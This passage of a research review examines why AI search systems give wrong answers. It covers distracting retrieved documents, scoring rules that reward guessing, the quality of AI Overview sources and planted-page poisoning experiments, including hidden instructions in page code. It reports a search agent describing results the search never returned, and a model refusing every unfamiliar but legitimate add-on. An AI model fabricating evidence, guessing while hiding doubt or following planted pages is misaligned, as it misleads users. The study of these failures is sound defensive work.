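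On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with the added documents. In one case, the model used the neighbouring answer to find the right one. The same document can therefore distract one model and help another, which makes it hard to filter out in advance.

The timing and format of the evidence may have affected how often Tongyi was misled. It adopted the neighbouring answer in 15% of runs when that answer appeared late in the search and 9% when it appeared early. Records laid out as a question and answer misled it 23% of the time, and ordinary prose 19%. With 100 questions per test, these differences could be due to chance. When GPT-5 mini was told to check what each piece of evidence supported, it adopted the neighbouring answer 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%. Its accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, so it must often have given another wrong answer or refused instead.

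Real search results rarely contain a document built around a near copy of the user's question, so 5.9 points is not an estimate of ordinary losses. But near misses also occur naturally. GPT-5's answer about Indian merchant mariners in the BBC test may be an example, if the figure in its source was for a slightly different group. A credibility rating would not catch this kind of error because nothing is wrong with the source.

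### More documents in a different order

If irrelevant or conflicting text confuses models, adding or reordering retrieved passages should change their answers. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,500 questions with 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages, in the retriever's order, reversed or shuffled.

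The researchers defined three measures of robustness: how often an answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it, how often a larger set of passages does at least as well as every smaller set, and how consistent the answers are when the order of the passages changes. All 11 models scored above 80% on each measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. These results are better than Mistral's in the first section, where its answers got worse between 20 and 100 passages.

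However, the first two measures also count a question as robust if the model gets it wrong every time, so a weak model can look stable. Even a version of Llama with one billion parameters scored above 80%. A model with a high score can also gain on some questions and lose on others. Larger models often did worse on the first measure because they answered more questions correctly from memory and so had more correct answers to lose, as the formula in the first section predicts. Showing a model its own draft answer alongside the passages made it more robust but limited how much it could gain from retrieval.

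### Is the retrieved text enough?

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which document held the answer. A deployed system has only the question and the retrieved text to work from. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the text sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The answer need not be true, so a false page can count as sufficient. Sufficiency is therefore close to the extended meaning of *r* in the first section, the chance of finding a page that appears to settle the question.

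Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples, and the researchers used the model to sort the texts supplied for 1,452 questions. They found that when the text was sufficient, the stronger models of the time usually answered correctly, but when these models failed, they tended to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Insufficient text led to many more false answers, but better retrieval alone would have corrected only some of the errors.

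Models also gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient text. Often they could answer without the text, or the text supplied the one step they were missing. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right. A rule that blocks every answer based on insufficient text would therefore suppress many correct ones. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%.

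Adding documents made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. But the models also became more willing to answer when the documents didn't contain it.

### Rewards for guessing

Models often answer after a failed search instead of saying that they don't know. This is a separate cause of error from poor search and poor reading. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing.

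Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model assigns its best guess probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for guessing and zero for declining, so it should always guess, however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, the expected score for guessing is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and the model should answer only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

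They point out that search doesn't remove this incentive, because a failed search lowers *p* but seldom to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% however good search becomes, because some questions have no available answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, tests one consequence of judging models by accuracy. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered factual questions twice and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy alone would reject it. The paper proposes stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

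Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards only for matching the expected answer, so that neither a wrong guess nor a refusal earned anything. Before training, the model declined 47% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the figure fell to between 3% and 14%. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a related finding that in 76.5% of runs, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had gathered enough evidence. These results show that the incentive can produce guessing, but because commercial developers don't publish their full training rewards, they don't show how much of the guessing in any particular product it explains.

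Newer and stronger models decline even less often in one such test. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed every passage containing the answer from a Wikipedia index and let seven agents search it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 declined only 0.4% to 2.3% of the questions. They answered 28% to 42% correctly from memory and 35% to 53% wrongly. The wrong-answer rates are upper bounds, because the scoring relied on matching particular words and missed some correct answers. Across all the agents, about 65% of the false answers repeated words from an irrelevant passage returned by the search.

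A user often can't tell which answers are guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers given without any doubt expressed, 40.2% were wrong.

Ordinary search tools contribute to wrong answers by returning their closest matches even when none contains the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced these passages with a message that the search had found no reliable results. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, the average share of declined questions rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. In the experiment, the message appeared every time the answer was missing, which no real tool can guarantee. A simple detector based on the search engine's own relevance scores caught only 16% to 37% of these failed searches for the smaller Qwen model. Search-R1, an agent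 trained only to match expected answers, declined less than 1% of the questions even when it received the message. In 72% of its wrong answers, it described finding information that the search had not returned.

The message also had little effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but a prompt telling them to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence had more. On one of the two question sets, it raised the share of questions that Opus declined from 0.4% to 21.4%. Wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%, while correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. Most of the answers Opus withheld were correct but unsupported by the search results, and the share of its remaining answers that were correct fell from 44% to about 30%. Sonnet lost fewer correct answers than wrong ones on both sets, so the prompt made its remaining answers slightly more reliable.

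## How reliable are the sources that AI search systems choose?

A model that reads its sources carefully will still give a false answer if the sources are wrong. One of Google's AI Overviews gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, originally a New York Times article, the overview cited three pages. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987.

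Nobody had tried to deceive the search engine in this case, as the people behind scam shops and propaganda sites do. Many other pages are also misleading without any such intent. Some were accurate when published but are now out of date, such as the old PayPal page behind GPT-5.6 Luna's wrong answer. Others are satire, such as the Radio France sketch that Gemini quoted as news. Posts on Facebook and Reddit, the second and fourth most cited sites in one test of AI Overviews, often come from people whose knowledge a reader can't check. A company's website is usually the best source for its own prices, but a poor one for whether a rival's product is better. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations across 651 queries were to brands' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's.

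Several pages that copy one original can look like independent confirmation. If three independent pages are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three copied the same original, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and more copies won't help. Copies can also push the true page out of the results, as they did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

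### A close match can be false

Embedding retrievers rank pages by how similar their meaning is to the question's. They are trained to place questions closer to passages that answer them and further from unrelated ones, but usually not to distinguish true passages from false ones. A page that wrongly names Toronto as Canada's capital is about the same subject as one that names Ottawa, so the two can get nearly the same score.

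Developers often build retrievers by giving a general language model this kind of training. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, compared 12 such systems with the models they were built from. Some were rerankers, which re-sort an initial list of results. Each test item had an opening passage and four possible continuations, one true and three with a small factual change. For example, one true continuation mentioned a "Telegraph Bill", which a false version changed to a "Wireless Bill". The researchers counted the continuation that an original model rated most probable as its answer, and for retrievers they used the one closest to the opening passage.

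The original models typically chose correctly 60% to 70% of the time. Most of the retrievers built from them scored 25% to 35%, and guessing would score 25%. Every retriever did worse than its original model, by 12 to 43 percentage points, with a median drop of 28.

Wu and colleagues then gave the best retriever 1,000 continuations to choose from, adding 996 from other questions to the original four. Its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, which they treat as further evidence of weakness. However, random guessing among 1,000 options would be right only 0.1% of the time. The retriever seems to have been very good at rejecting continuations about other subjects but barely better than chance at picking the true one from the original four.

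In another test, the researchers reworded the true continuations to make them less similar to the opening passage. One retriever and one reranker then correctly answered only about 30% of the items they had previously gotten right. This result is harder to interpret, because the false continuations kept their original wording, and a system close to guessing would lose many of its correct answers on any retest.

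The comparison isn't entirely fair, because retrievers are designed to find pages on a subject, not to complete sentences. Web search engines also use other signals, such as a site's reputation. But the results suggest that a better similarity score won't make the retrieved pages more truthful. In the first section's notation, it can raise *r*, the chance of finding a page that appears to settle the question, without raising *t*, the share of those pages that are true, so any increase in *t* has to come from another part of the system.

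### Trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested how well Google's whole system chooses sources. They sent it 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, about half on sports. Google returned an AI Overview for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

They rated sources from 0 to 1 using an index that combines expert and public judgements of news sites. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, while all the links on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.61. Social media probably explains much of the gap, since half of the first-page links led to social or video platforms, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations.

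The overviews' advantage disappears near the top of the page, where most people look. The first ordinary result averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the overview's sources. The top five results averaged 0.740, against 0.734 for the overviews' sources. The overviews scored higher only when the comparison included ten or more links. The index covered only 60% of the overviews' citations and 49% of the ordinary links.

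Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each with the pages that the overview cited. It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

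The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, partly because the researchers didn't download social media pages. If those pages supported every unmentioned or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures had also often changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. The study didn't check whether the cited pages were accurate.

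The paper's abstract describes source quality and claim support as largely independent, but the paper gives no statistic for this. Its figures by subject suggest the two may be related. The five subjects with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business, and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. This is weak evidence, because subjects differ in many other ways.

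### Medical questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested harder questions and also measured the quality of the answers. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians had written a scoring guide for each question. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results, even though overviews with citations averaged 8.5 citations each. The Cleveland Clinic made up 8.0% of the top-five results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations, and Britain's National Health Service made up 3.1% of the results but 1.5% of the citations. WebMD, a commercial publisher, had a larger share of the citations (2.0%) than of the results (1.4%).

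Agnoli and colleagues scored the pages on six criteria from two established checklists for health websites, one from the medical journal *JAMA* and the other called HONcode. The table shows the average share of pages that met each criterion.

| Criterion | Overview citations | Top five results |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified author or trusted health site (JAMA) | 50% | 50% |
| References (JAMA) | 48% | 49% |
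| Disclosure statement or policy (JAMA) | 32% | 35% |
| Visible date (JAMA) | 63% | 65% |
| Qualified author or recognised institution (HONcode) | 59% | 64% |
| Presents itself as a supplement to a doctor's care (HONcode) | 58% | 59% |

The overviews' sources did slightly worse on four of the six criteria: references, disclosure, dates, and the HONcode criterion on authors and institutions. The criteria measure transparency, so a signed, dated page with references can still give bad advice. The program that scored the pages agreed with human coders on 84% of 174 judgements, but those covered only 29 pages.

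The overviews' statements often lacked support from their citations. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The researchers used HallOumi, a model that compares statements with source text, to check 12,175 cited statements. It found support for 47.1%. On 100 statements that people also checked, HallOumi had recognised 76.1% of the supported ones and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. The researchers used these rates to correct the estimate:

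(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

After correction, an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements had support. The margin of error is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the human check was small. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the overviews.

GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the rubrics that physicians had written for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than overviews. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, so the overall score doesn't mean that 62% of their content was false. Some overviews did contain serious errors. In 2,065 cases, the rubric included a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim.

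The automated grading is also less certain than it looks. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, but that comparison covered only general criteria shared across many questions, and about 85% of the criteria in the audit were specific to one question.

### Why the two audits disagree

AI Overviews looked mostly well supported and better than ordinary results in the general audit, but poorly supported and worse than ordinary results in the medical audit. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared.

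| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Trending searches, mostly a few words long | Health questions, typically about 30 words long |
| Credibility measure | Ratings of whole sites | Checks of individual pages |
| Ordinary results used for comparison | Whole first page | Top five, without videos |
| Pages that could support a claim | Any page cited in the overview | Only pages cited for that statement |
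| Claims or statements with support | 89.0% | 56.7%, after correction |

The audits nearly agree on source credibility when they use the same baseline. Xu and colleagues also found the overviews' sources slightly less credible than the top five results.

The difference in groundedness is harder to explain. The medical topic alone is probably not the cause, because health was the best-supported subject in the general audit, at 94.8%, though that figure came from only 74 overviews. Longer and more complicated questions may explain some of the gap. Before correction, support in the medical audit fell from 52.2% for questions with the simplest rubrics to 46.3% for those with the most complex. The stricter rule about which page counts probably matters too, because a statement can be supported by one cited page while the link beside it leads to another.

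A third test falls between the two. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that sources supported 67% of the claims in Google's overviews for short factual questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the page. Oumi also sells software for building models like the one that checked the claims. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the benchmark's answers were wrong.

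### Groundedness and accuracy

If sources determine whether an answer is true, overviews with better sources and better-supported statements should score higher on the physicians' rubrics. Agnoli and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, using a score that combines accuracy and completeness. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures always rise together, −1 when one always falls as the other rises, and 0 when they have no consistent relationship.

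| Compared with the overview's score | All questions | Short questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cited statements with support | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| JAMA criteria met by cited pages | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| HONcode criteria met by cited pages | 0.10 | 0.11 |

These relationships are all weak, and even the largest would explain only about 1% of the variation in ranking. The correlation between support and accuracy alone was also 0.01. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

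The researchers offer three explanations. Medical pages may be out of date or disagree with expert consensus. Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may rely more on its parametric knowledge than on the pages. Or it may write the answer first and then look for citations that fit. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right without comparing the same model's answers with and without retrieval.

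Errors by the automated scorers tend to pull correlations toward zero, but they are unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship. The margin of error for the support correlation runs from −0.02 to 0.05, so even if scoring errors had halved the correlation, the true value would be no more than about 0.1.

A bigger problem is that the scores measure different things. Overviews lost most of their points for leaving things out, but groundedness concerns only what an answer includes. An overview consisting of one well-supported sentence would be perfectly grounded and still fail most rubrics. A more direct test would check whether supported statements were true more often than unsupported ones, but the study didn't do this.

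The comparison with uncited overviews is also uneven, because Google left out citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions but 6.4% of low-risk ones. Overviews for high-risk questions scored higher, mainly because some of these questions described emergencies, and the overview earned points for sending the user to a doctor. Uncited overviews may therefore have scored well because of the questions they answered. Google may also have retrieved pages for them without showing links.

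On simpler questions, Oumi's test did find that correct overviews were better supported, with sources backing about 68% of their claims, compared with roughly half in incorrect ones. But accuracy rose and support fell when Google upgraded the system from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On 158 questions tested both times, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

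AI search systems can also misreport the good sources they cite. One overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which listed Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

These results are good evidence against treating a well-cited answer as an accurate one, but much weaker evidence that sources don't affect accuracy. The medical audit, for example, observed which pages Google displayed but did not vary the documents given to Gemini. Experiments that give the same model different documents, such as those by Leto and colleagues, show large effects on the answers. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time, while Oumi found errors in 9% of the overviews that used the model. The two tests may have used different questions, but the gap suggests that retrieval helped, even though many of the citations were poor.

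### AI-written pages

AI-written articles are now common enough to change what a search returns. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that they have made up about half of new English-language articles since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). They have been less common in search results. In May 2024, Graphite found that AI had written 12% of the articles in Google Search and that human-written articles tended to rank higher.

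In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-written pages among those cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and ran 19,154 cited pages through a detector, which labelled about 16% of them as AI-written. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. Only 2.9% of the flagged pages came from the 25 most cited sites, so most were on sites that the chatbots rarely cite.

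The true share may be higher because the detector, which correctly identified 200 human-written texts, missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. The audit didn't check whether the pages were accurate. Some were research papers in a US government archive, and an AI-written page can be more accurate than a human-written one.

Some retrievers favour AI-written text, but this seems to depend on how developers train them. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) had retrievers rank human-written passages alongside AI rewrites of the same content. Before training on search data, a retriever called Contriever put the right human-written passage first for 27.7% of scientific queries and the AI version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the most widely used dataset for such training,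 the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers had mixed preferences before this training, and all of them favoured AI text after it. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that the preference comes from the training data. Passages marked relevant differ from the others in fluency and word choice, much as AI text differs from human text, so a retriever can learn to favour that style.

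Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated how content farms could affect search results. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages from Google and had a small model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 articles by combining those pages. The AI articles made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy hardly changed, from 68.2% to 67.7% when BM25 ranked the results and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model did.

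The AI articles may have ranked well partly because they were more accurate. A language model judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. However, all 20 articles drew on the same ten pages, so agreement among them adds little evidence, and an error in one page could reappear in many articles. This risk is less visible in the accuracy figures.

Over several rounds, this recycling can also make answers less varied. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work for Graphite, had models answer questions, turned the answers into articles and gave those articles back to the same models as sources. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, GPT-5.2 at first named xQc in half of its answers. Five rounds later, it named him in all of them and no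 longer named another streamer, Ninja.

Druck and Smith excluded questions with a single correct answer, so their results concern variety, not truth. They also added no new human-written pages during the simulations, which probably made the answers converge faster than they would on the real web. They found that models cited their own articles unusually often, even after accounting for quality. By contrast, *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found no general advantage for AI-written versions of retrieved documents. AI authorship made little difference to accuracy when the versions kept the same amount of answer-bearing content.

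## What does a planted false page do to an answer in controlled tests?

Most of the bad pages described in the last section reached the web through error, neglect or humour. Their effect on answers is hard to measure, because outsiders rarely know which pages a system read or what it would have answered without them. In a controlled test, researchers add a false page to otherwise unchanged search results and compare the answers with and without it.

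A planted page changes an answer only if the search returns it and the model relies on it. If the page appears in one search in 50 and the model relies on it half the time, it changes 1% of the answers. In the first section's notation, false pages in the results lower *t*, the share of apparently decisive pages that are true, while *s* is the chance that the model answers correctly despite a false page. Most of the recent tests guarantee that the search returns the page, so they measure only how often the model relies on it.

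### Poisoned document stores

Early experiments targeted systems that search a fixed collection of documents. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers added five false texts per target question to a collection of about 2.7 million texts. The system then gave the researchers' chosen answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. A large collection offers little protection when the model reads only the few texts closest to the question.

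Later work showed that the number of competing true texts matters much more. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attack methods on standard question sets and on versions with extra texts that gave the correct answer. The extra texts cut the success rate of one of the *PoisonedRAG* methods from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA.

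The true texts seem to have helped both by pushing many planted texts out of the results and by giving the model something to weigh against those that remained. When the researchers let the system retrieve more texts from the expanded stores, it retrieved more planted ones, but the attacks did not succeed more often. The most effective attack still worked on about half the questions.

Many of these experiments measure the retriever more than the model's judgment. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), five planted texts led the model, Llama 3 8B, to give the attacker's chosen answer on 72.8% of HotpotQA questions, even though the system re-sorted 100 candidate texts before choosing five for the model to read. But about 89% of the texts the model read were planted, so it had almost nothing true to compare them with.

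### One false article in an invented world

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave models plenty of true evidence and one prominent false article. They had GPT-5 write 15,476 articles for 77 websites in four invented worlds, each with its own laws, companies and events. About 43% of the sites were unreliable by design. They dropped every question that GPT-5 could answer at least twice in four tries without searching, which left 587 questions.

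Each search returned the titles and snippets of ten articles, and the model could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. In the planted condition, an extra false article about the question's subject appeared at the top of the first search results, and the true articles stayed available. Each model attempted every question ten times in each condition.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, false article on top | Share of ordinary accuracy kept |
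|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored almost zero in both conditions, so their results reveal nothing about false articles.

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four independent articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million, and the planted one gave $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read only the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

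The models hardly searched more when the false article contradicted the other sources, even though the prompt told every model to be sceptical and compare sources. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the article and 6.45 without it. The models' stated confidence also stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so a user could not have used that confidence to spot the wrong answers.

People did far better with the same search tool, scoring 98% without the planted article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. But the comparison between people and models is weak because it covered only 50 questions from one world, and participants seem to have answered each question in both conditions, so they may have remembered some answers.

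Shah and Ozgur suspect that models put too much trust in whatever comes first. But they tested only the top position, and position made little difference in other experiments. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents in the searches of agents that write long research reports. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. Position may matter more in *Synthetic Web* because the model has to choose which articles to open. The large drop may also have come from the false article being detailed and on exactly the right subject, wherever it ranked.

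### False sources that support one another

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would endorse a false claim by recommending an invented product or service. The researchers gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agents searched stored Google results in which the researchers had replaced one or three of the ten entries. A recommendation counted as an endorsement even if it came with a warning such as "consult a professional".

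The study compared six kinds of manipulation. Instructions to the model hidden in a page's code worked in 0.3% of cases, and claims hidden there worked in 2.4%. A false snippet above an honest page worked in 1.2%. A single source posing as an authority worked in 14.2%, three sources that agreed in 24.8%, and three that cited one another in 37.2%. With no planted pages, no model recommended any of the invented products.

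Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended one even with planted pages. The table gives endorsement rates for eight of the other models.

| Model | All six kinds | One false authority | Three that agree | Three that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
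| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Most models gave far more weight to three sources that cited one another than to a single source, although such sources may all go back to one original. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed a product in 39% of cases with one planted source, 55% with two that agreed and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made little difference.

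Zhu and colleagues found a weaker effect. With one false document, their six open systems adopted its claim in an average of 54.7% of reports, and adding more documents never raised that average above 61.0%. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, however, going from one document to three raised the rate from 27% to 54%. Additional documents seem to matter most when the first has not already led the model to adopt the claim.

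Counting only endorsements misses some of the influence. When the three sources cited one another, 15.0% of the answers that did not recommend the product still moved noticeably towards the false claim.

### How the resistant models resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that the planted results looked coordinated and based its answer on the other search results. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.36 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied more on what it had learned in training. That would work well against an invented brand of password manager, because its training already covered several real ones.

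Another test supports this explanation. The researchers asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that models probably know much less about. With three planted sources, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented add-on and gave the command to install it in all ten cases. Across OpenClaw and two similar products, it accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. The same model can therefore have a high *s* on familiar subjects and a very low one on unfamiliar ones.

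Claude accepted none of the add-ons, but with ordinary search results it also gave no useful answer to any of the ten OpenClaw questions. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using one of its add-ons. A model that rejects every unfamiliar name will reject real products along with invented ones. Because a model can avoid endorsing a false claim without giving a right answer, subtracting the endorsement rate from 100% gives only an upper limit for *s*.

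### What the two defence conditions changed

Chen and colleagues also tested three of the more vulnerable models under two other conditions. In one, they added a prompt telling the model to examine sources, treat web content as possibly hostile and require two or three independent sources for a claim. In the other, they ran the model inside OpenClaw's standard software.

| Model | No defence | Added prompt | OpenClaw software |
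|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models but worked better against some kinds of manipulation than others. For Gemini 3 Flash, it cut the endorsement rate for hidden claims from 18.2% to zero, but the rate for three sources that cited one another rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. Requiring several sources offers little protection when all of them are planted and the model can't tell that they are connected.

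OpenClaw's software more than doubled Gemini's endorsement rate for a single false authority, from 27.3% to 59.1%, but lowered it for the other two models. The researchers didn't identify which part of the software caused these changes. They also had to order the agents to search, because MiniMax otherwise did so in only 0.3% of cases. An agent that never searches avoids planted pages even if it is bad at judging sources.

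### One bad page among real results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, mostly in September 2025, under conditions less favourable to the planted page. Each test added a single unreliable page after five real Google results, and only in the first search. The 300 test cases covered five harms: misinformation, advertising, bias, dangerous advice and instructions hidden in a page. The table shows how often the page produced the intended harm. In the first two columns, the system searched once, using the user's own words. In the third, the model could run up to three searches of its own.

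| Model | Misinformation, one search | All harms, one search | All harms, model's own searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.7% | 90.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.9% | 85.5% | 70.8% |
| o4-mini | 76.1% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.9% | 18.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Without the planted page, the same harms appeared in 0.81% of answers on average, so the page caused nearly all of them. The rates are not estimates for ordinary questions, because Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if the planted page had already misled Qwen3-8B. They discarded more than 80% of the misinformation cases they generated.

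Forcing GPT-4.1-mini to keep searching made it much less likely to be misled. With a limit of three searches, the planted page misled it in 74.6% of cases when it could stop early, and in 49.9% when it had to use all three. With nine compulsory searches, the rate fell to 36.7%. Like the models in *Synthetic Web*, GPT-4.1-mini could have checked the claim but usually stopped searching too soon. Extra searches might help less against a real campaign, whose pages could also appear in later results.

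Dong and colleagues also estimated how often poor pages appear in ordinary search results. They used GPT-4.1 to write queries for 1,000 fictional users and classify the 8,933 pages that Google returned. It labeled 380 pages (4.3%) as probable content farms, which publish large amounts of low-value text to attract search traffic. Each search returned at most ten pages, so these could have appeared in anywhere from 38 to 380 of the 1,000 searches. The researchers report no human check of the labels, and a shallow page full of advertisements can still be accurate.

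In another test, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search. Its answer changed on 46. In many of those cases it became more accepting of risky or unproven treatments, often after reading personal blogs. This suggests that ordinary bad pages mislead models, though far less often than false pages written for a particular question.

### Recognising a false page and using it anyway

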